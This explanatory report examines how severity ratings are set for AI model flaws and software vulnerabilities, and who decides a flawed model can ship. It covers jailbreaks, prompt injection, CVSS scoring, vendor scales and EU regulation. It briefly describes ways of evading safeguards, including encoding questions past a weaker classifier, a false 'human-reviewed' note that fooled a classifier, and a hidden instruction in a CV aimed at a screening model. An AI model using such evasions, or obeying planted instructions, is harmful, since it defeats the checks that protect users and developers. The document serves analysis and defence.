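# How severity ratings for AI model vulnerabilities are set, and who decides that a flaw is acceptable to release

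## What it means to call an AI flaw "not severe"

A severity rating for an AI model is a judgement of how much harm somebody could do with a weakness in the model, stated as a score or as a band such as low, high or critical. Developers cannot at present build a model without weaknesses, so for each one that comes to light, somebody has to decide whether to release the model, or keep it available, with the weakness still there. This decision is called risk acceptance. It draws on the severity rating but is separate from it. The phrase "not severe" blurs the two, because it can be either a finding about harm or a way of announcing that the release will go ahead.

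The question became public in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on AI developer Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for every user, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

A flaw is any weakness in a model or its safeguards that lets the model behave outside its intended limits. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the term because "vulnerability", the usual word in software security, covers only weaknesses that damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that treats one group of customers worse than another may damage none of these. The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so a developer who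 never wrote down the scope is accountable for little. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit safety or security policy.

The choice of definition matters because people can disagree about whether there is a flaw at all before they rate its severity. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found seven vendors that exclude reports where the "attack" results from expected model behaviour. When a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

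### How a released model is built, and where flaws arise

The product that people use is a model surrounded by safeguards, which are measures to stop it from giving dangerous help. The underlying model has all the abilities its training produced, including some that its developer does not want strangers to have. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Staff and software monitor the product by reviewing past use for patterns of misuse, and they close accounts. The developer may also limit who gets access.

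Fable 5 shows how much a product can depend on these outer layers. Anthropic released it together with Claude Mythos 5 and says that both share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore give someone access to Mythos 5's capabilities.

Each layer fails in a different way. Refusal training uses examples, and what a model learns from them may not carry over to unfamiliar input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. Classifiers can also miss text they should catch. Government testers working with Anthropic found that they could get text past an early classifier by adding a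 false note that a human had already reviewed it. Monitoring often catches misuse only after the model has answered. The software around the model has ordinary bugs, which the older system for software vulnerabilities already handles.

Developers stack these layers hoping that one will catch what another misses, a strategy called defence in depth. They can also make a single layer stricter than it needs to be. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. Users find it annoying, but it means that someone who gets past the classifier may get only help the developer would have been willing to give.

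### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that will discuss any novel in its catalogue but must not give away an ending. A reader asks it to write an obituary for the butler in one mystery, and the obituary names the murderer. The trick works because that butler dies in the last chapter, and it doesn't work on the other books. This is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific thing. Another reader writes every question in a simple letter code that the model can read but the safety classifier can't, and can then get the ending of any book in the catalogue. This is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

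The letter code has real counterparts. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

Anthropic adds a lower grade, the minor jailbreak, which unblocks only content in the safety margin or in the ambiguous area just beyond it. It considers narrow jailbreaks that unblock something harmful to be typically of low to moderate severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker, and universal ones to be the most concerning. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but breadth is a poor measure of harm. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks one very dangerous answer could matter more than a universal jailbreak of a model that can produce little dangerous content.

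### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

Software security professionals have spent decades learning to grade bugs, and they have a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). That approach works poorly for model flaws, for reasons that come up in almost every dispute about severity.

Flaws in AI models are statistical. A coding error usually produces the same failure under the same conditions, whereas a jailbreak may work on the fourth try and fail on the fifth. People also expect models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use but a report of an easy way to evade the filter is valuable. There are other outputs, however, that a developer cannot accept even once. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports about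 a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 50% chance over ten attempts corresponds to a p of about 7%. A technique with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and a developer may close the account after repeated attempts. Even so, a researcher can be right to call a jailbreak reliable when the developer correctly reports that it fails 99% of the time.

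Developers can also rarely remove a model flaw for good. The usual comparison is with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data in advance. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent defence. They predict the next fragment of text from all the text before it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling a screening model to approve it, and the model may do so.

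The hidden line is strictly a prompt injection, an attack through material that the model reads, while jailbreaks usually come from the user, but the difficulty is much the same. Developers harden a model against jailbreaks by training it on examples of successful attacks, and attackers then look for attacks unlike those examples. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse. Anthropic said in June 2026 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not possible for any developer, and that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Its fix for the bypass that led to the export controls blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier now flags harmless coding requests more often.

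Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find in some leading models. UK AISI reported finding one in every system it had tested, in work covering models released up to October 2025. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known technique and more than 7 hours to break the second with a new one. By July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI could not break two of the four leading models it tested. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and costs that varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

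That result is a lower bound on the effort a jailbreak takes, but it doesn't prove that none exists. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the testers automatically combined jailbreaks from a catalogue of over 60 common ones. UK AISI, which succeeded in 7 hours, had to invent something new. The leaderboard's tests also found numerous universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Developers can't currently offer a model that nobody can jailbreak, so when they consider a release they have to decide how difficult a jailbreak should be. Much also depends on whether they can reverse the decision later. A company that hosts its own model can update the safeguards for everybody at once, but it cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, people have already downloaded.

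Finally, the harm from a flaw also depends on factors outside it, such as what the model can do. A prompt that gets past a model's refusal to discuss dangerous chemistry yields nothing useful if the model knows no chemistry, and even a capable model may comply but give a wrong answer. UK AISI cautions that its measure of compliance does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

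Severity also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. Capability gain, or uplift, is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. The baseline is the set of existing tools and models used for comparison. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell that month would have given an attacker a large advantage, assuming no other tool could find it. A model that finds it today gives an attacker no advantage, because every scanner detects it. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the severity falls from serious to nil. Unlike a software bug, a jailbreak can become nearly harmless because a competitor's product has the same flaw.

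Relying too heavily on the baseline can hide risk that builds up across releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that, for models with downloadable weights, small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one even when each looks acceptable by itself. The same concern applies to flaws. If every developer measures against what others have already released, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the baseline climbs.

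### Harm, tolerance and authority

Calling a flaw "not severe" can be a claim about how much harm it enables, how much risk is tolerable, or who is entitled to make that judgment.

In another version of the publisher example, staff discover the obituary trick a week before the chatbot's launch. The sales director and the author of the mystery agree from the test results that about two hundred readers a year will learn the ending too early and that nothing worse will happen. The director wants to launch on time because the chatbot should sell thousands of books and the only quick repair would make it refuse ordinary questions about characters. The author wants to wait for a better repair because the ruined mystery is hers and most of the extra sales will go to other writers.

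The publisher and the author agree about severity. They disagree about how much loss is acceptable and for whose benefit, so more testing would not resolve the dispute. The contract lets the publisher launch without the author's consent, but it doesn't establish which of them is right.

People can partly answer the first question for real models by running the technique, counting successes and trying the same task on weaker models. This still takes some judgement. Experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted noted that a severity assessment has to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society, and a flaw can rank low on one and high on the other.

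The second question depends on risk tolerance, the level of risk that a person or organisation is willing to take on. Risk includes probability as well as severity, so a developer might accept a severe flaw that almost nobody could exploit and refuse a mild one that anybody could. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies often set their tolerance implicitly, through policies and habits. On the third question, they found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In practice the developer usually answers all three questions, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which one it was answering when it called a flaw "not severe".

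### The parties

Six kinds of party recur in disputes over flaws:

- The developer trains the model, builds the safeguards and ordinarily decides on release.
- A business partner sells access to the model or builds products on it, and so has customers of its own to protect.
- A contracted tester attacks the model at the developer's request, a practice known as red-teaming, and reports back to the developer.
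- A government tester does similar work for the state. The two that matter most are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Anthropic credits the two bodies with finding weaknesses in its classifiers both before and after deployment.
- A regulator has legal powers over the developer, which a tester as such does not.
- An outside researcher finds a flaw without having a contract or an official role.

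Outside researchers have the weakest position. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell a company about a jailbreak (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing). Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only 3 let people report anonymously. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels.

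One organisation can hold several of these roles. Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the export controls on Fable 5, its cloud service sells access to the model, and it is working with Anthropic and other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

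## How software flaws are scored, and who assigns the score

Software security is the closest precedent for grading AI flaws. Since 2005, companies and researchers have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to describe the severity of software vulnerabilities. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the system. A scorer chooses a value for each of several metrics, and a fixed calculation turns those values into a score from 0 to 10. Scorers publish the values with the score, as a line of abbreviations called a vector, so anyone who doubts the score can see which values they disagree with.

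FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and that people should not use it to measure risk. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities at work and found that 56% still use CVSS in their risk assessments.

### Scoring Log4Shell

Log4Shell was a 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker only had to get a program to log a certain line of text, for instance by typing it into a search box. Log4j would then fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

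The base score describes the flaw itself, leaving out how anyone has deployed the software. In version 3.1 of CVSS it rests on eight metrics, and Log4Shell takes the worst value on all of them:

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Log4Shell | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Network (N) | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low (L) | 0.77 |
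| Privileges required (PR) | Whether the attacker already needs an account or special rights | None (N) | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file | None (N) | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component | Changed (C) | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker can read | High (H) | 0.56 |
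| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High (H) | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can shut the component down | High (H) | 0.56 |

The vector is therefore AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H. With the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ ≈ 0.915.
2. Convert the result into an impact score, using the formula for changed scope: 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 6.05.
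3. Multiply the first four weights into an exploitability score: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.
4. Add the two scores and multiply by 1.08, because the scope is changed: 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) ≈ 10.7. The scale stops at 10, so the base score is 10.0.

In the first step, each additional type of loss raises the result by less. Total loss of confidentiality alone produces 0.56, adding total loss of integrity raises it to 0.81, and adding total loss of availability raises it to 0.915.

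A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. A single metric can move a flaw from one band to another. If Log4Shell's scope were unchanged, it would score 9.8, still critical. If the attacker also needed someone to click on something, it would score 8.8, which is high.

FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands by judgement, then adjusted the formula's constants until the scores roughly matched those bands. Wunder and colleagues cite a critique by Spring and colleagues, who argued that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. Spring and colleagues later objected that the metrics also ignore consequences for human life, for example when the flaw is in a medical device.

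That second objection is stronger for AI. The CVSS formula returns zero whenever the scorer sets confidentiality, integrity and availability all to "none", whatever the other five values are. A literal reading therefore gives 0.0 to a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the jailbreak exposes no private data, alters no records and takes no service offline.

### Adjusting the score to circumstances

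The base score deliberately excludes circumstances, but two optional groups of metrics account for them. The first group covers things that change over time: whether working attack code exists, whether a fix is available and how reliable the reports are. FIRST calls these temporal metrics in version 3.1. They can only lower the score, and not by much. An official fix multiplies it by 0.95, so Log4Shell falls from 10.0 to 9.5 once there is a patch. Even if there were also no attack code and the reports were doubtful, it would still score 8.0, whereas a jailbreak's severity can fall to nothing.

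The second group, the environmental metrics, describes a particular organisation's systems. A hospital might decide that availability matters most on its patient-monitoring network, or note that a vulnerable server has no internet connection. The security company Rapid7 (2023) points out that only the organisation that runs the software can supply these values.

Version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, renames the temporal group "threat" and reduces it to one metric, the state of exploitation. If scorers leave the threat and environmental metrics blank, the score assumes the worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends filling them in, but many organisations don't take the time. Only 55% of the scorers whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed used the optional scores at work. The score in news reports and databases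 is nearly always the worst-case base score.

Version 4.0 also replaces the formula with a lookup table. The designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used the answers to rank them. To score a flaw, a program gives it a level on each of six sets of related metrics. In the scoring code distributed by Debian, a free operating system, the six levels form a "macro vector", and the program looks up that vector's score in the table. It then adjusts the score slightly for the flaw's position within its group. Log4Shell gets 10.0 under this method too.

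The lookup table makes it clearer that the scores come from expert judgement, which goes straight into the table, but nobody can check a score with simple arithmetic. The new version also changes the metrics that scorers had found hardest to agree on. It drops the scope metric, and scorers instead rate damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. It also splits attack complexity in two and distinguishes passive from active user interaction.

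### How far scorers agree

FIRST intends a vulnerability to get the same score whoever assigns it. To test this, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 participants, who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, to each score four vulnerabilities of common types.

In one of the vulnerabilities, an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs in the browser of everybody who visits. FIRST's guidance counts visiting the page as user interaction, and 58% of the participants agreed. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said that the attack came over the network and 30% said that it was local. Roughly 60% chose "unchanged" for scope and 40% chose "changed" on each of the five vulnerabilities for which the researchers examined it. With that split, two scorers picked at random would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins.

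Individual scorers are also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same vulnerabilities, and 68% of these participants changed their severity rating for at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings changed.

Participants who had used CVSS for more years were not measurably more accurate. Consulting the official documentation while scoring did help, but over 30% of participants had never opened it. One participant, scoring a missing security setting that was hardly a vulnerability, admitted to arbitrarily choosing a physical attack vector to force the score down to low. CVSS can't prevent scorers from deciding on a severity first and then choosing metric values to produce it, and the resulting score still looks like a measurement.

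The researchers had picked vulnerabilities and metrics that experts had called contentious, so the figures probably overstate disagreement about ordinary flaws. Two older studies that Wunder and colleagues summarise used mostly random selections and still found considerable disagreement. In 2015, Holm and Afridi had 384 participants score vulnerabilities under version 2, and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from the official US ratings. In 2020, Allodi and colleagues had 73 people score 30 vulnerabilities. Security professionals and security students were more accurate than computer science students, but their scores still varied widely.

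Most scorers know about these limitations and use CVSS anyway, because a rough shared scale is better than none. Problems arise when an organisation attaches a strict requirement to a threshold, such as "fix everything above 9.0 within a week", and whether a flaw crosses that threshold depends on who scores it.

### Who assigns the score

A score normally belongs to an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains the list with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects government networks and infrastructure. CISA is a different body from CAISI.

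Organisations other than MITRE write most CVE entries. The programme authorises these organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to issue identifiers, describe vulnerabilities and, if they wish, score them. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 458 CNAs in 40 countries by mid-2025. Many are vendors that handle flaws in their own products. When somebody reports a flaw in Windows, for example, Microsoft decides whether it is a vulnerability, writes the public description and assigns the first score. According to Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A*, the vendor or originator computes the base score and does not expect it to change.

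The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies every CVE entry and adds details to it. NIST previously aimed to score every entry itself, even when the CNA had already done so. It ended this practice on April 15, 2026, because it could not keep up (NIST, 2026). Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog had been growing since early 2024.

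NIST now prioritizes vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order. It lists all other vulnerabilities without scheduling further work on them. Even for priority vulnerabilities, it no longer routinely adds its own score if the CNA has supplied one. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, NIST analysts score a vulnerability that has no score, and may add a score when they notice that the existing one conflicts with the CVSS guidelines or with public information. Anyone can email NIST to ask for a separate score.

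The rest of 2026 made a return to the old practice unlikely. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one tracker listed 97,664 entries for the year by November 14, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Even at its record 2025 pace of nearly 42,000 entries a year, NIST would have processed fewer than half of that year's entries. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. In August NIST asked for public comment on modernising the database, including whether severity scoring systems are still sufficient (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026).

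CISA fills part of the gap. It can add information to other organisations' entries, and it keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. In September 2026 it also published a framework for improving the quality of CVE data, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. These measures don't provide an independent check on every vendor's score, and most vulnerabilities now have either the vendor's score alone or no score.

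The dispute process is better suited to arguments about whether a flaw exists than to arguments about how severe it is. A vendor or another authoritative party can challenge an entry that it thinks describes no real vulnerability, and the entry then carries a "disputed" tag. The CNA can also reject a submission before publication. A complaint that a CNA won't settle can go to the organisation above it in the CNA hierarchy, and eventually to MITRE or CISA. A researcher who can't get an answer from a vendor can ask CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to mediate. Some people see CERT/CC as a model for AI. Somebody who accepts the entry but not the score has a weaker remedy. NIST may agree to publish a second score, which appears beside the first without replacing it.

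### When the vendor and an outsider disagree

NIST scored many vulnerabilities that CNAs had also scored, so the two sets of scores can be compared. Zhang and colleagues collected about 44,000 such cases up to January 2025 and found that the scores differed in about 61% of them. For 73% of the CNAs, NIST and the CNA disagreed on at least one metric in the typical entry.

A 2019 flaw in runC shows how this happens. runC is a program that starts containers, which are sealed-off compartments for running software, and the flaw let a malicious container break out and take over the machine. Three companies that distribute runC with their versions of Linux scored the flaw, and so did NIST. Zhang and colleagues also asked two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves to score it. All five vectors agree except on attack complexity and privileges required. The scores here come from putting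 each vector through the formula:

| Scorer | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| NIST | Low | None | 8.6 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

The analysts found that an attacker first needs full control inside the container, so they rated the privileges required as "high". None of the four published scores is based on that rating. The analysts gave the flaw a 7.7, the same score as Red Hat, even though they disagreed with Red Hat on both metrics, so matching scores don't mean that two scorers agree about the flaw.

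Part of the disagreement followed the wording of the public descriptions. SUSE and Red Hat used one description and rated the complexity high, while Canonical and NIST used another and rated it low. Some of it may also reflect real differences between products. A Linux distributor may switch on a protection by default that makes an attack harder, so its lower score is correct for its own customers. CNAs told Zhang and colleagues that they also have internal information, and sometimes working attacks, that NIST never sees. This private information is the best argument for letting vendors score their own flaws, but it also means that outsiders can't check the scores unless vendors publish their reasons.

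Every score in the runC case falls in the high band, but disagreements can also put a flaw in different bands. Wordfence, a company that finds flaws in website software, disagreed with NIST about user interaction for one 2023 vulnerability, and their ratings ended up in different bands. Individual CNAs also score similar flaws inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's entries that had the same description, type of weakness and affected product. In 75 of 159 groups, Microsoft had given different vectors to entries that looked identical, and NIST had done the same in 62.

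The regression by Zhang and colleagues gives little evidence that vendors routinely understate the severity of their own flaws. They report that vendors who disagree with NIST tend to score about 1.2 points higher than NIST, but the 1.2 points compare vendors with other kinds of CNA. The model's baseline is about 1.5 points below NIST, so a vendor's predicted score is only slightly below NIST's. This is an average, so a vendor could still understate the few flaws that would embarrass it most.

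The same researchers found more agreement after January 2025. The share of CNAs whose typical entry differs from NIST's on at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%. CNAs have started to write longer descriptions, which probably helped. But the measure counts an entry as agreed when NIST has published no score of its own, so it also improves whenever NIST scores less, and NIST had a backlog throughout that period. NIST has now stopped adding a second score to most entries, so measured agreement should rise further even if actual agreement doesn't change.

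### What to do about a flaw, and how likely an attack is

People responsible for computers want to know whether they have to act now and whether anybody is likely to attack. A severity score leaves out both, but two other systems address these questions directly.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an instruction. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the version that CISA uses, which has four branching points:

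- Exploitation: whether there is no sign of it, a public demonstration, or active use by attackers.
- Technical impact: whether the attacker gains partial or total control of the vulnerable component.
- Automation: whether an attacker could automate the early stages of an attack and so hit many targets.
- Mission and well-being: how much the organisation's essential work and the public's welfare depend on the system.

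The result is one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving the leadership and fixing it as soon as possible. Suppose a hospital had found Log4Shell in its patient records system in December 2021. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, they could automate the attack and gain total control, and the hospital could not work without its records, so the label would be "Act". A company running the same component on a server nobody depended on could get a less urgent label, although the CVSS base score would be 10.0 in both cases.

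The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability within the next 30 days. The model uses data such as the vulnerability's age, the software's vendor, online mentions and the availability of attack code. The estimates, which FIRST updates daily, do not account for how much damage an attack would do.

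The likelihood of exploitation needs its own score because attackers exploit few vulnerabilities. Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's estimate that they exploit about 1.4%, a share that has stayed stable as the total number of vulnerabilities has grown. An organisation that treats every high severity score as urgent will spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks.

Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and a fourth system to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. After they sorted the scores into bands, agreement between any two systems was no better than chance. Fixing everything in a system's top three bands would mean fixing more than half of the vulnerabilities under CVSS and four under EPSS.

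This is less damning than it sounds, since a forecast of attacks and a measure of damage ought to differ. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), a smaller comparison, concludes that disagreement between the systems does not by itself show that any of them is wrong. More seriously, EPSS gave few warnings. Fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities that entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had ever had an EPSS score above 50% beforehand. This doesn't prove the forecasts wrong. If EPSS gives 100 vulnerabilities a 10% chance each and attackers exploit ten of them, the forecast was accurate, even though none of the ten passed 50%. But an organisation that waits for a high EPSS score will usually wait too long.

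### Deciding to ship with a known flaw

These systems help people decide what to do about a flaw, but none gives anyone the power to stop a release. For most software, the vendor has that power. Large products ship with long lists of known bugs, some of which affect security, and the vendor decides which fixes can wait until after release.

Many vendors use a bug bar, an internal rule about which severity levels block a release. Microsoft's 2010 guide to its Security Development Lifecycle gives the example of a rule that a product may not ship with any known vulnerability rated critical or important, the top two of Microsoft's four levels. The guide says a team should never relax the bar after setting it. Setting the bar early lets people agree on it before they know which flaws it will catch and before a launch date is at stake.

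The bar still leaves room for judgement. Under the same guide, a security adviser reviews the product before release and can pass it with exceptions if the team agrees to fix the remaining problems later. If the adviser and the product team can't agree, the adviser withholds approval and the team can take the matter to senior executives. The executives who accept the risk work for the company that profits from the release, while most of the people the flaw could harm are its customers. A vendor can also avoid the bar by rating a flaw one level lower, so it matters who assigns the rating.

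After a product is released, customers and governments make their own risk decisions. A customer can delay installing the product or disconnect it. In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the vulnerabilities in its catalogue of exploited flaws by set deadlines. The order applied only to the agencies, so vendors could keep selling the affected software.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, regulates the release itself. Annex I requires that products with digital elements "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". Because it sets no CVSS threshold, a flaw's score alone doesn't determine whether a product can be released. Even a flaw with a medium score can keep a product off the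 market if attackers could use it in practice.

The manufacturer keeps a good deal of discretion. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own cybersecurity risk assessment. The manufacturer also certifies its own compliance for most kinds of product, though some more sensitive categories need an outside assessor. But its decisions are no longer final, because national authorities can order it to correct, withdraw or recall a product. Breaking the essential requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

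The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, but takes effect in stages:

- From June 11, 2026, the rules on the bodies that assess products apply.
- From September 11, 2026, manufacturers have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They owe an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.
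- From December 11, 2027, the remaining obligations apply, including the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities.

Products on the market before the last date are exempt from the ban unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty covers them too.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI models. The Act covers software products and the remote processing they need to work, so it could cover a chatbot's phone app and the servers behind it, but it may not cover a service that people reach only through a website. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A bug that exposes other users' conversations clearly fits that definition, but it is much less clear whether a jailbreak does. If every jailbreak counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, developers who expect every model to be jailbroken would have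 trouble releasing any.

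## Severity scales that vendors and security groups made for AI products

Several organisations have written severity scales for AI. Microsoft and Red Hat grade flaws in their own products. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has extended CVSS to cover AI agents. 0din, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores the jailbreaks. The Microsoft, Red Hat and OWASP scales mostly measure damage to data and systems, as CVSS does.

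### Microsoft

Microsoft's guidance on AI flaws goes back to November 2019, when Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's bug bar. In August 2023 the company published a classification that outside researchers could use too. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that getting text into a model's prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does, for example by making it perform a completely different task.

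Under the 2023 rules, a flaw was out of scope if only the attacker saw the manipulated answer. It got a higher rating if the product showed the answer to other users or used it to make decisions that affected them. Suppose a shop's chatbot summarises product reviews. A customer who tells it to describe a kettle as dangerous misleads nobody else. But if the customer hides the same instruction in a review, everybody who asks about the kettle may get a false warning.

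This reasoning is standard in security, where a flaw normally lets one person do something to another person's data or computer. It works badly for jailbreaks, because somebody who extracts instructions for a weapon is the only person who sees the answer, and the potential victims may never have used the product.

The current version rates the resulting damage more directly. Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, the rating is Important. The same two ratings apply when an attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as an image, to make the model misread it. Microsoft's security response staff treat the ratings as guidelines and also consider how easy the attack is.

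When an attack infers secrets from a model's answers, Microsoft rates its severity by how confidential the secret is. Copying a model by querying it is Critical if the model's weights are confidential and Low if they are public. Discovering that a particular person's record was in the training data is Moderate at most, even if the data came from a psychiatric clinic. Microsoft no longer counts extracting a system prompt (the standing instructions that a service gives its model) as a vulnerability. It has also dropped the 2023 category for tampering with a model during training.

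Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm is in scope if it includes information that is not readily available to the public. This is a simple yes-or-no test of capability gain. A jailbreak that obtained new instructions for a nerve agent would therefore be in scope but unrated, while a prompt injection that stole a colleague's calendar could be rated Critical.

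### Red Hat

Red Hat, a company best known for its version of Linux, rates security flaws in the AI models it provides to customers. Red Hat uses four levels:

| Rating | What the flaw lets an attacker do |
|---|---|
| Critical | Easily read, change or delete other users' data, or act with their privileges, without any action by those users |
| Important | The same, but a user has to do something first |
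| Moderate | Make the model unavailable, or steal other users' data from it without authorisation |
| Low | Corrupt the model through malicious fine-tuning (extra training), so that it gives wrong or harmful answers |

The definitions of Critical and Moderate overlap. Both include stealing other users' data, and a scorer has to guess whether the words "from the model" distinguish them.

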